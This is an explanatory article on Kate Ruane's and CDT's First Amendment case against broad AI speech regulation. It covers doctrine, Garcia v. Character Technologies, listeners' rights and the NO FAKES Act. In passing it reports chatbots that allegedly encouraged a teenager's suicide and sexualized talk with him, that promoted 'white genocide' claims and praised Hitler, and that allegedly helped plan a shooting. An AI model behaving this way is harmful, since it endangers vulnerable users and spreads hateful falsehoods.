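# Kate Ruane's case for First Amendment limits on AI regulation

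## Who is Kate Ruane, and which free speech rules does her argument rely on?

Kate Ruane is an American lawyer who directs the Free Expression Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonpartisan nonprofit founded in Washington in 1994. She has spent most of her career on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech". According to the Family Online Safety Institute's profile *Kate Ruane*, she spent eleven years as a legislative attorney at the Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, and three at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). She then led US policy at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and ran the US free expression programs of PEN America, a writers' organization, where she worked against book bans and laws restricting drag performances.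 CDT lobbies lawmakers, files briefs in court and advises technology companies on their products. It supports some AI regulation, and in its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) it counted the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI among the year's "important wins".

Ruane argues that laws on the text, images, audio and video that AI systems produce must satisfy the First Amendment, mainly because the people who use those systems have a right to receive information and to shape it. She accepts that AI can be regulated, but wants rules to aim at defined harms. She has also urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it replaces them with federal protections that are at least as broad.

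### Her own words, CDT's filings and joint letters

Readers have to piece this argument together from sources of uneven weight. Ruane's own words count for most, but few of them are about AI. Her most direct comments on it come from a September 2026 briefing on Capitol Hill (transcript from the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026), where she spoke off the cuff and named several questions she considers open. Her December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, reproduced by Hendrix (2025) in *Transcript*, is more deliberate, but most of it concerns children's privacy, age checks and social media. AI comes up near the end, in the warning about state laws. She appeared for CDT both times, so her words can fairly stand for its position too.

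It is less safe to attribute CDT's positions to Ruane. CDT and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital rights group, filed a joint brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. EFF describes the brief as an account of how language models work and of the kinds of protected speech at stake. The brief is good evidence of what CDT thinks, and Ruane, who heads CDT's free expression project, presumably agrees with its main argument, but the two organizations chose the wording and arguments. Similar caution applies to statements by her deputy, Becca Branum, who made the point about users' access to information in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

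Coalition letters are even weaker evidence of Ruane's own views. In 2024 CDT joined the ACLU, EFF and several other groups in a letter opposing the No AI FRAUD Act, a House bill against unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. According to WIRED's *The ACLU Fights for Your Constitutional Right to Make Deepfakes* (2024), the groups argued that the mere prospect of a lawsuit could scare people away from satire, parody and opinion. Because groups that sign a joint letter have to agree on wording they can all accept, it shows that CDT was willing to oppose the bill on these grounds, but gives little indication of how much weight Ruane herself would put on each of them.

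### The rules courts apply

The First Amendment restricts Congress directly, and states and cities through the Fourteenth Amendment, but it does not restrict private companies. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded many internal documents from AI companies after their chatbots ranked Donald Trump low among presidents. Users cannot sue a company under the First Amendment over such a ranking, but the amendment does limit what Bailey can do, because he is a state official. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* sets out the traditional view, under which the ranking was none of the government's business.

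Companies can have their own First Amendment rights against the state. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate political content. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts on procedural grounds, but Masnick (2026) writes on the blog Techdirt that the Court made clear in its opinion that the First Amendment protects moderation.

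A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject, message or viewpoint. A ban on AI-made videos of election candidates is content-based because an official has to look at what a video depicts to know whether the ban covers it. A limit on loudspeaker volume after 10 p.m. is content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker says. Courts presume content-based restrictions invalid and make the government justify them, a rule that Mind Matters (2024) quotes from the Supreme Court.

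Legislators often try to stay on the neutral side of this line by regulating a product's design, but this does not always work. At the December 2025 hearing, Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, cited a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling that a law requiring platforms to assess the risk of harm to children can become a content rule rather than a design rule, because the platform must judge which speech is harmful.

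Most content-based laws must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the means that restrict speech least. Few laws pass. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez ruled against AB 2839, a California law on election deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio). He acknowledged that fear of manipulated media might be well founded, but in a passage that DC Journal quotes, he pointed to a less restrictive remedy, "counter speech", which means answering the video instead of banning it. A ban on campaigning close to polling places did survive strict scrutiny, in the Supreme Court case *Burson v. Freeman* (1992). Free Speech Center's *Political Deepfakes and Elections* sets that case beside *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), where the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

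Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. The government's interest need only be substantial, and the law may restrict somewhat more speech than the least restrictive alternative would. Courts use it mainly for content-neutral laws. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied it to the statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market, and upheld it on the ground that it kept Americans' data out of China's reach. Courts also apply a version called the *Central Hudson* test to commercial speech such as advertising. It requires a substantial interest and a regulation that directly advances that interest and is no broader than necessary.

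Predictions about which laws will fail these tests quickly become outdated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, Coleman (2026) told Kentucky legislators in January 2026, on behalf of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), that courts were striking down state restrictions on social media, citing a district court's order against an Ohio law. By June, the Sixth Circuit had sided with Ohio, a ruling that Masnick and Gellis (2026) report with dismay.

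Under the **overbreadth** doctrine, a court may strike down a whole law if it reaches a substantial amount of protected speech beyond its legitimate target. The court may do so even when the state could have punished the challenger's own conduct under a narrower law. Texas made certain election deepfakes a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, and Reason reports that a state appeals court held the law unconstitutional on its face, partly for overbreadth. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July over Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" tools, which strip the clothes from pictures of real people, and the dispute is ongoing. A post in Masnick and Gellis (2026) condemns the tools but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad." *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) reports that the case had reached the Eighth Circuit by November.

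Challenges to a whole law have become harder to win since *Moody*, because the challenger now has to set out the law's full range of uses and show that the unconstitutional ones outweigh the rest. In the Florida half of that case, for example, the trial judge found the law unconstitutional in 2021, but in June 2026 he turned down both sides' requests for judgment without a trial.

Under the **vagueness** rule, people must be able to tell what a law forbids. A vague law leads cautious speakers to keep quiet about lawful things and lets officials pick whom to punish. Reason makes this complaint about Minnesota's older election deepfake law, which relies on the words "deepfake" and "disseminate" and threatens repeat offenders with up to five years in prison. Someone deciding whether to reshare a clip, for example, would want to know whether that counts as disseminating it. Ruane's House testimony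 raises the related problem of laws that are too broad. She welcomed a new draft of the Kids Online Safety Act because it narrowed an "overly broad duty of care", a general legal duty on platforms to prevent harm to minors.

**Compelled speech and the *Zauderer* test.** The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plate. Laws that compel disclosure are content-based because they dictate what someone must say, so courts apply strict scrutiny by default.

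Businesses get less First Amendment protection when a law requires them to state a plain fact about what they sell. The rule comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might owe costs. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest, and must not unduly burden the speaker. Courts have applied this test to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat, and most laws judged under it survive.

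Qualifying for review under *Zauderer* is difficult. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial topic. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, where the science was disputed. Some judges would go further and limit *Zauderer* to correcting deceptive advertising, though Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position.

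California's AB 2013, which makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, shows why the choice of test matters. When xAI challenged the law, Judge Jesus Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers compare models, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*. In March 2026 he declined to block the law, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and the company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are implicitly distinguishing disclosures that tell users how a product works from those that make a company criticize its own product. If they are right, small differences in wording could determine whether courts uphold the same disclosure requirement.

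**Unprotected speech.** The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, and FIRE accepts that these exceptions apply equally to AI-generated speech. A chatbot-written email that poses as a bank's to obtain passwords is fraud. A fabricated video of a named shopkeeper taking bribes can be defamation, which requires a false statement of fact, harm to reputation and some fault by the speaker. Incitement means urging lawless action that is both imminent and likely, such as telling an angry crowd to burn the house in front of them. A voice message warning a judge that she will be shot is a true threat. Obscenity covers a narrow class of sexual material without serious value. That class is wider for children, which is why in 2025 the Supreme Court let states require proof of age on pornography sites.

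FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* describes these exceptions as "few, narrow, and carefully defined", and falsehood alone is not among them. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. A ban on every misleading deepfake therefore cannot be justified on the same grounds as fraud or defamation law unless it also requires a victim, a harm, and a guilty state of mind.

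### Whether the First Amendment applies, and whether a law survives it

Whether the First Amendment applies to an activity is a separate question from whether a particular law survives First Amendment review. The Supreme Court addressed them in that order in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are speech, applied strict scrutiny, and then struck the ban down. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, regards Justice Scalia's opinion in the case as a safeguard for new communications technologies generally. Ruane quoted the same opinion before Congress for the principle that government may keep protected material from children only in "relatively narrow and well-defined circumstances".

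In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the challenged law, and upheld the law anyway. Joel Thayer, who testified beside Ruane for the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, overstated that ruling when he told the subcommittee it had rejected the idea that regulating an algorithm triggers First Amendment scrutiny.

Where the First Amendment does not apply, a government needs little more than a rational reason to act, and EFF warns that it could then ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Many laws can still apply to protected speech. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that much AI output is protected and that courts can still attach liability to some of it, depending on a rule's purpose and its effect on speech. A court can even let a claim go forward without deciding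 whether output is speech. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, the judge in *Garcia* let the company invoke its users' rights, declined at that stage to call the chatbot's words speech, and allowed claims that treated the chatbot as a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, and no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning.

Ruane is confident that the First Amendment applies to AI but much less sure which laws would survive a challenge under it. She thinks it is "pretty clear" that AI systems involve speech interests. She is unsure who should be held responsible for harm when one company develops a model, another deploys it to the public, and a third may have written the safety policies.

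## Why does she treat AI output as protected if machines have no rights?

Ruane thinks AI output is protected mainly because its users have First Amendment rights. At the September 2026 briefing on Capitol Hill, she agreed that "robots don't have First Amendment rights" but said that their users do, according to the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy transcript. She said people have a right to receive information from a chatbot and also to "actively develop" it, by which she seems to mean steering the answers with their own questions and instructions. She called users' rights and those of developers and deployers "mutually reinforcing", but said the speech interests belong "particularly" to people trying to understand the world through "this new mediator".

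She spoke for about three minutes and cited no cases. The fuller argument is in the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed jointly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and that EFF lawyers signed. It argues both that a chatbot's output carries the expression of the people who build and use it, and that readers have a right to receive the output even if its source has no rights.

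### The human choices behind a chatbot's words

CDT and EFF describe a "chain of expression" that begins with training data. Developers choose the books, websites and images a model learns from, and often pay people to label them. A company that wants to block sexual images, for instance, may have workers mark training images as sexual or nonsexual. Critics have faulted Amazon, Google and Microsoft for image tools that rated pictures of women as more sexual than comparable pictures of men. CDT and EFF count even this bias as an expressive choice, but that claim is weak if nobody at the companies noticed it.

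The developer next writes a model specification, which sets out how its model should behave. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI told its model not to give detailed steps for dangerous activities such as making nuclear weapons. In reinforcement learning, people then rate the model's draft answers by the company's criteria, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. A company that sells to lawyers might ask raters to favor formal language. It could also ask them to favor answers critical of abortion and mark down information about how to get one.

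Companies make more specific choices once a chatbot is ready for the public. A system prompt gives the chatbot standing instructions before the conversation begins, such as "You are a cheerful and friendly research assistant". The brief's most vivid example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which brought up allegations of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked unrelated questions. CDT and EFF attribute this to programmers' instructions, although the news story they cite is an August 2024 piece about Grok's image generator. Many companies also write stock refusals for questions about politicians or sex, and those are plainly the company's own words.

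Users add their own expression. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about trees, or for a polite email about a neighbor's loud music, is using it as a writing tool. This is the least controversial part of the argument. Even Stanger and Schneier (2026), who want companies to be liable for what their systems produce, make an exception in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* for output that a person adopts as their own.

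CDT and EFF also say that users can instruct a chatbot without realizing it. In 2023 a *New York Times* journalist was astonished when Microsoft's chatbot said it had secret, destructive desires. The groups say his prompts had led it to play along, so the output reflected his own "desire to create speech with a particular meaning". It is odd to credit a man with a message he neither intended nor recognized. The same reasoning would make a distressed teenager partly the author of whatever a chatbot wrote back.

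The brief uses ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, to show that programmers can express themselves through software without knowing exactly what it will produce. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a rule to each. If the user mentioned "my mother", it asked about other family members, but "my father" led to questions about the father and the user's relationship with him. These rules reflected some of Weizenbaum's assumptions about families. He could not foresee every reply, because ELIZA often built its questions from the user's words. For legal support, CDT and EFF cite *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), where the Supreme Court recognized that cable companies speak by choosing which channels to carry, though they don't control every word on them.

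ELIZA is a good answer to the objection that a chatbot's output is unpredictable, but it is less helpful on the question of who wrote that output. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules and stock phrases himself, whereas the staff of a modern AI company shape a model's tendencies and the model generates almost all of the sentences.

### The reader's right to receive

The second argument rests on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech* that few Americans of the time wanted to be on a list of people who had asked. The Court ruled that the law interfered with the rights of American readers, and did not decide whether foreign governments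 had any speech rights. Volokh thinks the same reasoning applies to AI.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. It relied partly on a constitutional right to "receive information and ideas". Georgia could still prosecute people who sold such films, so the viewer had a right that the seller lacked.

CDT and EFF also rely on *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), where the Court called the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount". This precedent is risky for them because the Court used those rights to uphold a federal rule that made broadcasters give reply time to people they had attacked on air. A state could similarly argue that users' rights justify making chatbots present both sides of a controversy, though the ruling rested on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies and may not extend to chatbots.

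Courts also limit who may sue as a listener. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court required a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". CDT and EFF say that chatbot users always have such a connection because they ask for the output.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The case that prompted the brief began in October 2024. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had become attached to a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the chatbot had sexualized conversations with him and encouraged him to take his own life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that she sued the company and Google for negligence and under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

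The company asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. It also invoked its users' right to receive the characters' words. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests a tactical reason for stressing users' rights. A company that never claims to be the publisher of a chatbot's words can still deny that role when someone sues it for defamation.

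In a May 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway accepted the company's appeal to its users' rights but left open whether the chatbot's output was speech (summarized in Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). Courthouse News quotes her as saying the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She wrote that the company could not simply say chatbots resemble video games, because the answer depends on *how* they resemble them. Stanger and Schneier write that she accepted neither the company's free speech argument nor its claim to be a service rather than a product. They omit that she accepted the appeal to users' rights, the part of the argument Ruane cares about most.

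Goldman calls the idea that there was no speech here "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the judge could reasonably have asked who the speaker was.

CDT and EFF wanted an appeals court to settle the matter immediately, and took no position on who should win the case. Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports that Conway rejected four outside briefs as unhelpful, presumably including theirs. She then refused to allow the appeal because the case would go on even if the appeals court reversed her, and because the appeals judges would have to analyze the factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). The January 2026 settlement came alongside others with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.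 The court papers did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

Other cases may produce an answer. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself. The widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She is contesting the same defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) found in July 2026 that courts had not yet given definitive guidance.

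Two rulings from that summer bear on the question indirectly. In Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a judge let a conservative activist's defamation suit over false AI-generated statements go forward. That is compatible with Ruane's position, because defamation is unprotected whatever tool produces it. The other ruling fits her position less easily. TikTok, Meta and YouTube argued that California's restrictions on personalized feeds for minors burdened their users' speech rights as well as their own. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, found that the companies had not shown a likely violation of those rights. The case was not about chatbots, but it shows that a company can lose even when it invokes its users' rights.

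### Does speech need someone who meant it?

The main objection to protecting AI output is that no one intends its message. A law clinic at the University of Colorado made this argument in *Garcia* on behalf of three youth groups. In *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, Grigic summarizes the clinic's argument that language models produce text by applying statistical methods to training data, without human intent or expressive purpose. The legal scholar Peter Salib adds that systems like ChatGPT, unlike video games, are built to produce almost any message, so their output is not a communication from the developer or the user. Some Stanford law graduates would go further and require "speech certainty", which Navaroli explains as the idea that speakers must know what they said when they said it.

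The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice*. According to Stanger and Schneier, the Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's curation when it carries out the platform's own editorial standards, but did not address algorithms that respond only to users' preferences. A chatbot does some of both, since it follows its developer's specification and also does what the user asks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners give control to an AI tool.

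Barrett was raising a hypothetical, and her concurrence is not binding. Goldman calls it "a slender reed" for Conway to have relied on. Stanger and Schneier overstate the law when they write that the Court's doctrine already depends on the difference between words a person chooses and output a machine generates. Still, her question is hard for the developer argument, which requires somebody at the company to have chosen something to express.

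CDT and EFF can answer it for part of what a chatbot produces. Someone chose the message when a company wrote a stock refusal or told its chatbot to push a topic, and someone chose a style when raters rewarded a friendly tone. But neither choice means that the company intended a particular sentence in a particular conversation. Character Technologies replied in *Garcia* that courts need not look for a "particularized message", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. *Hurley* (1995) gives this argument some support, because the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a parade that had no single theme. However, those organizers were choosing among marchers who had their own messages.

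The companies have also made their claim to authorship harder to believe. Stanger and Schneier note that xAI told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building Grok is expressive. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. OpenAI, alongside its free speech defense, argues that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Those two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a newspaper could disclaim accuracy too, but it is awkward for a company to disown some messages while claiming others as its own.

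The objection is much weaker against the listener argument. If the sender in *Lamont* needed no rights, a chatbot needs none either. The Colorado clinic draws an analogy with copyright, which protects only human authors, but copyright exists to reward authors and eventually expires. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, the technology trade association that brought *Moody*, gave a good counterexample at the September briefing. Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though he has been dead for more than two thousand years and has no First Amendment rights.

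But Aristotle, the propagandists in *Lamont* and the filmmakers in *Stanley* were all people who meant what they expressed. These cases establish that the sender doesn't need rights, but not that there can be speech without a human sender. CDT and EFF assert that protection does not depend on whether the information is "inherently 'expressive'", but people made the material in every case they cite for this. Those cases therefore leave open the question Conway raised when she accepted that users have a right to receive speech but asked whether there was any speech to receive.

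The best argument for protecting AI output rests on what readers lose when it is suppressed. If a state suppresses an accurate explanation of its tax law because officials dislike it, citizens lose as much whether an accountant or a chatbot wrote it. The legal scholar Alexander Tsesis resists this kind of argument in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* (2026) because, he says, the First Amendment's core purpose is to protect human expression and self-government. But self-government depends on what citizens can find out as well as what they can say. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the abolitionists had defended the public's right to hear contested ideas as well as the right to voice them. The argument from readers' losses still needs a limit, because a blood sugar monitor also informs its user, and few people would call its readings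 speech.

Even with the gap closed, a court would have to decide whether a given law or lawsuit burdens the right too much. *Garcia* is about the hardest case for listeners' rights, because the listener was a vulnerable boy. Goldman, who thinks the output was obviously speech, is "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating a right to receive it on these facts. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government that a minor's supposed right to be groomed by a "mechanistic predator" was repugnant to the First Amendment. In the same article, Volokh worried about letting juries decide such questions at all. He said that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide, and that he would not want a jury to rule that unreasonable.

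### How much of a chatbot's design is expression?

The speakers at the September briefing agreed that chatbots raise First Amendment questions but differed on how far the protection reaches. Barthold took the broadest view. He said people have a right to use tools of speech as well as a right to read output, so a state can't target a newspaper by taxing its ink and paper. He deliberately put the companies' own rights third but described them broadly. He said companies make expressive decisions when they choose training data and shape a chatbot's sense of humor and how hard it pushes back when a user seems wrong. His essay in *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) also treats AI output as speech rather than conduct.

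Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) shares his fear of officials who want to control which viewpoints people see. She called this probably the largest First Amendment danger in the area. But she thinks only some of the things developers do are expressive and "a lot of them are not", so courts will have to consider a chatbot's features one by one.

For example, the difference would matter for a law that required chatbots to stop agreeing with users who describe plans to hurt themselves. On Barthold's account, the law interferes with an expressive decision, so the state must justify it under the First Amendment. Iorio would first ask whether the chatbot's tendency to agree expresses anything.

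Conway's order is closer to Iorio's approach. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not over the "ideas or expressions" in it. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about flattery, which consists of words, but he is less convincing about a missing reporting button. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks because the government could not require them, but he wrote that before the Supreme Court let states require proof of age on pornography sites.

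Ruane said she agreed with Barthold and had little to add, but her own wording was more cautious. She spoke of the First Amendment applying to "aspects" of how companies design and deploy AI systems, and left questions about liability and AI agents open. Her position fits Iorio's approach at least as well as Barthold's.

### What officials could do if output had no protection

CDT and EFF warn that even a temporary ruling leaving output unprotected could encourage governments to control what chatbots tell people. A state might require a chatbot to "teach the controversy" when someone asks for evidence of evolution. It might forbid chatbots to write wedding vows for same-sex or interracial couples, or make them suppress evidence that the virus behind COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. CDT's Becca Branum gave Bloomberg Government another example, a rule allowing chatbots to produce only output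 that recognizes two genders.

These examples are hypothetical. CDT and EFF say that policymakers are already considering new controls, but cite no bill that would do any of these things. Missouri's attorney general did react to a chatbot's viewpoint by demanding documents after chatbots ranked Trump low, though that demand was not a ban.

The examples also depend on different arguments. A couple who ask for wedding vows and read them aloud are expressing themselves, so they would have a strong claim even if the chatbot's output had no protection of its own. Someone who asks about evolution or the lab-leak theory only wants to learn something. If the developer's claim to the answer is weak, that person has to rely on the right to receive information, so Ruane's case depends heavily on courts extending this right to text without a human author.

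Protecting AI output would still allow for liability. Ruane told the briefing that the First Amendment "has never been absolute". A court that followed this approach could let a jury hear claims like Garcia's and still strike down a ban on lab-leak evidence.

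## When do bans and labels for AI content go too far?

CDT's most detailed objections to an AI speech bill concern the NO FAKES Act, versions of which Congress has been considering since 2023. The bill covers digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. In a July 2025 letter, CDT and eight other groups, including the ACLU and EFF, urged the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance it. They wanted Congress to first examine how far existing law already addresses the harm, then fill any gaps with narrow legislation. Like other joint letters, this one is better evidence of CDT's position than of Ruane's.

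The sponsors reintroduced a revised bill in May 2026. The current text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give everyone a property right over digital replicas of themselves. A person who knowingly shared an unauthorized replica with the public would owe at least $5,000 per work. Heirs would hold the right for ten years after the person's death and could keep renewing it for up to seventy.

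### What CDT and its allies object to

The groups' broadest objection is to the bill's definition of a digital replica, which covers "highly realistic" computer-generated representations of an identifiable person, whether or not they deceive or harm anyone. Suppose a woman makes a realistic video of a retired ballplayer wishing her father a happy birthday, and posts it publicly with a note that it is fake. Under the bill, she has shared an unauthorized replica, and she cannot use the note as a defense. She would not be liable for fraud or defamation, because she has neither lied to anyone nor injured anyone.

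CDT's *NO FAKES Concerns Letter* (2024), which opposed an earlier version of the bill, called the proposed right "a content-based regulation of protected speech". The bill's supporters have a precedent for treating a performance as property. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act. But the station had taken the performance he made his living from, while a new video that comments on a public figure usually takes nothing comparable.

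Some of the opponents' examples no longer apply to the bill. FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression* gives the hypothetical example of a teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for showing fourth graders an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The bill's 2026 text exempts accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they have no commercial purpose. It also exempts historical portrayals that do not pass for authentic recordings.

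The groups also think it would be too easy to get lawful material removed. Someone who found a replica on a platform would send a notice, and the platform would have to take it down quickly to be sure of avoiding liability. The groups complained in 2025 that neither the notice nor the complainant's review of the material had to be objectively reasonable. Under the new text, complainants must state a good-faith belief that the material is an unauthorized replica and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. Anyone who skips reviewing the material can owe $25,000. But good faith depends on what the complainant believed, so a politician who sincerely thinks a cruel parody isn't parody would meet that requirement.

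After a valid notice, sites built around user uploads would also have to remove later copies, a duty known as notice and staydown. They would find the copies by matching a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. The groups expect sites to use automatic filters for this. The bill requires fingerprints precise enough that false matches are nearly impossible, so a filter should not catch a different video of the same person. But a filter cannot detect how somebody is using the file. If a journalist uploads the same clip to explain why it is fake, the filter will treat her copy like the original.

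Platforms would have good reason to act even on doubtful notices. Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what users post, has an exception for intellectual property law, and the drafters placed the NO FAKES Act within it. A platform that wrongly left a video up would owe at least $25,000 in most cases. EFF puts the risk at up to $750,000 per work, but that ceiling applies only to platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures. More importantly, EFF is right that reasonably judging a video to be satire would not reduce a platform's damages. The bill reduces them only for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica at all.

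Complainants could also learn who posted the material without a judge's approval. They would give a court clerk a copy of the notice, a draft subpoena, and a sworn statement that they want the name only to protect rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. This may be the bill's worst feature for anonymous critics of powerful people, because revealing a name, unlike removing a video by mistake, can't be undone.

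### Trump's video of Kamala Harris

CDT and the other groups considered how the 2025 bill would apply to an AI-generated video that Donald Trump posted to X during the 2024 campaign. The video purports to show Kamala Harris speaking at an arena in Chicago in front of a Soviet hammer and sickle. The groups consider it parody, but acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree about whether the bill covers it or the Constitution protects it.

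Under the current text, the process would start when Harris or her representative sent a notice. The groups warned that any member of the public could send one, but the 2026 bill requires representatives to swear that they have authority to act. Harris would state that the video is an unauthorized replica and that the exception for satire does not apply.

X would then have to decide whether the video is "highly realistic" and, if so, whether it is "bona fide" satire. If X removed the video, it would owe Harris nothing, but it would also have to take down matching uploads, including reposts by people mocking Trump. If X left the video up, it could be liable to Harris if a court disagreed with its decision.

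Trump could respond with a counter-notice, the most significant change in the 2026 bill according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). He would have to sign it in front of a notary, give his contact details, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and explain briefly why the video is satire. X would then have to wait at least fourteen days before putting the video back, so a video removed in the last week of October would not return until after the election. If Harris sued within that time, X would have to keep the video down. If nobody sued, the bill would still only set terms for a platform that "opts to" restore the material, although Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes restoration as automatic in that case.

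Trump would probably win in court. He was a candidate ridiculing his opponent's politics, which seems to fit the exception for "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody." He would still have to pay his own lawyers unless the judge found that Harris had sued in bad faith. An anonymous user who posted the same video would be much worse off. Her counter-notice would have to include her name and address, and X would pass a copy to Harris, so many people in her position would give up the video.

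### The sponsors' reply and the state of the bill

The sponsors reply that the bill already protects legitimate speech. Besides satire and commentary, it exempts news reports, documentaries, biographical portrayals and fleeting uses, unless the replica is sexually explicit. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn has defended the bill as a tool against online scams that would be illegal offline.

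The scam argument justifies only part of the bill. A scam has to deceive someone, but the bill covers even replicas prominently labeled as AI. Disregarding such labels makes more sense when a singer's cloned voice competes with her own records, since fans may stream the clone knowing what it is. A law aimed at that problem could cover commercial recordings and exclude political videos.

The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the exceptions form a closed list, and that the First Amendment does not require speech to be "bona fide" or "consistent with the public interest". The objection matters more on a platform than in court, because a judge would have to apply the Constitution to a speaker whose work fell outside the list, while an employee sorting through hundreds of notices would probably stick to it.

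CDT and its allies predicted in 2025 that the bill would "struggle to survive constitutional review". That seems too confident if they meant the entire bill. *Moody* made it harder to challenge a whole law, and many uses of this one, such as suits over fake endorsements or cloned songs, would be easy to defend. The bill also lets courts strike down one provision and keep the rest. A challenge to the subpoena or staydown rules, or a defense by an individual parodist, would be more likely to succeed.

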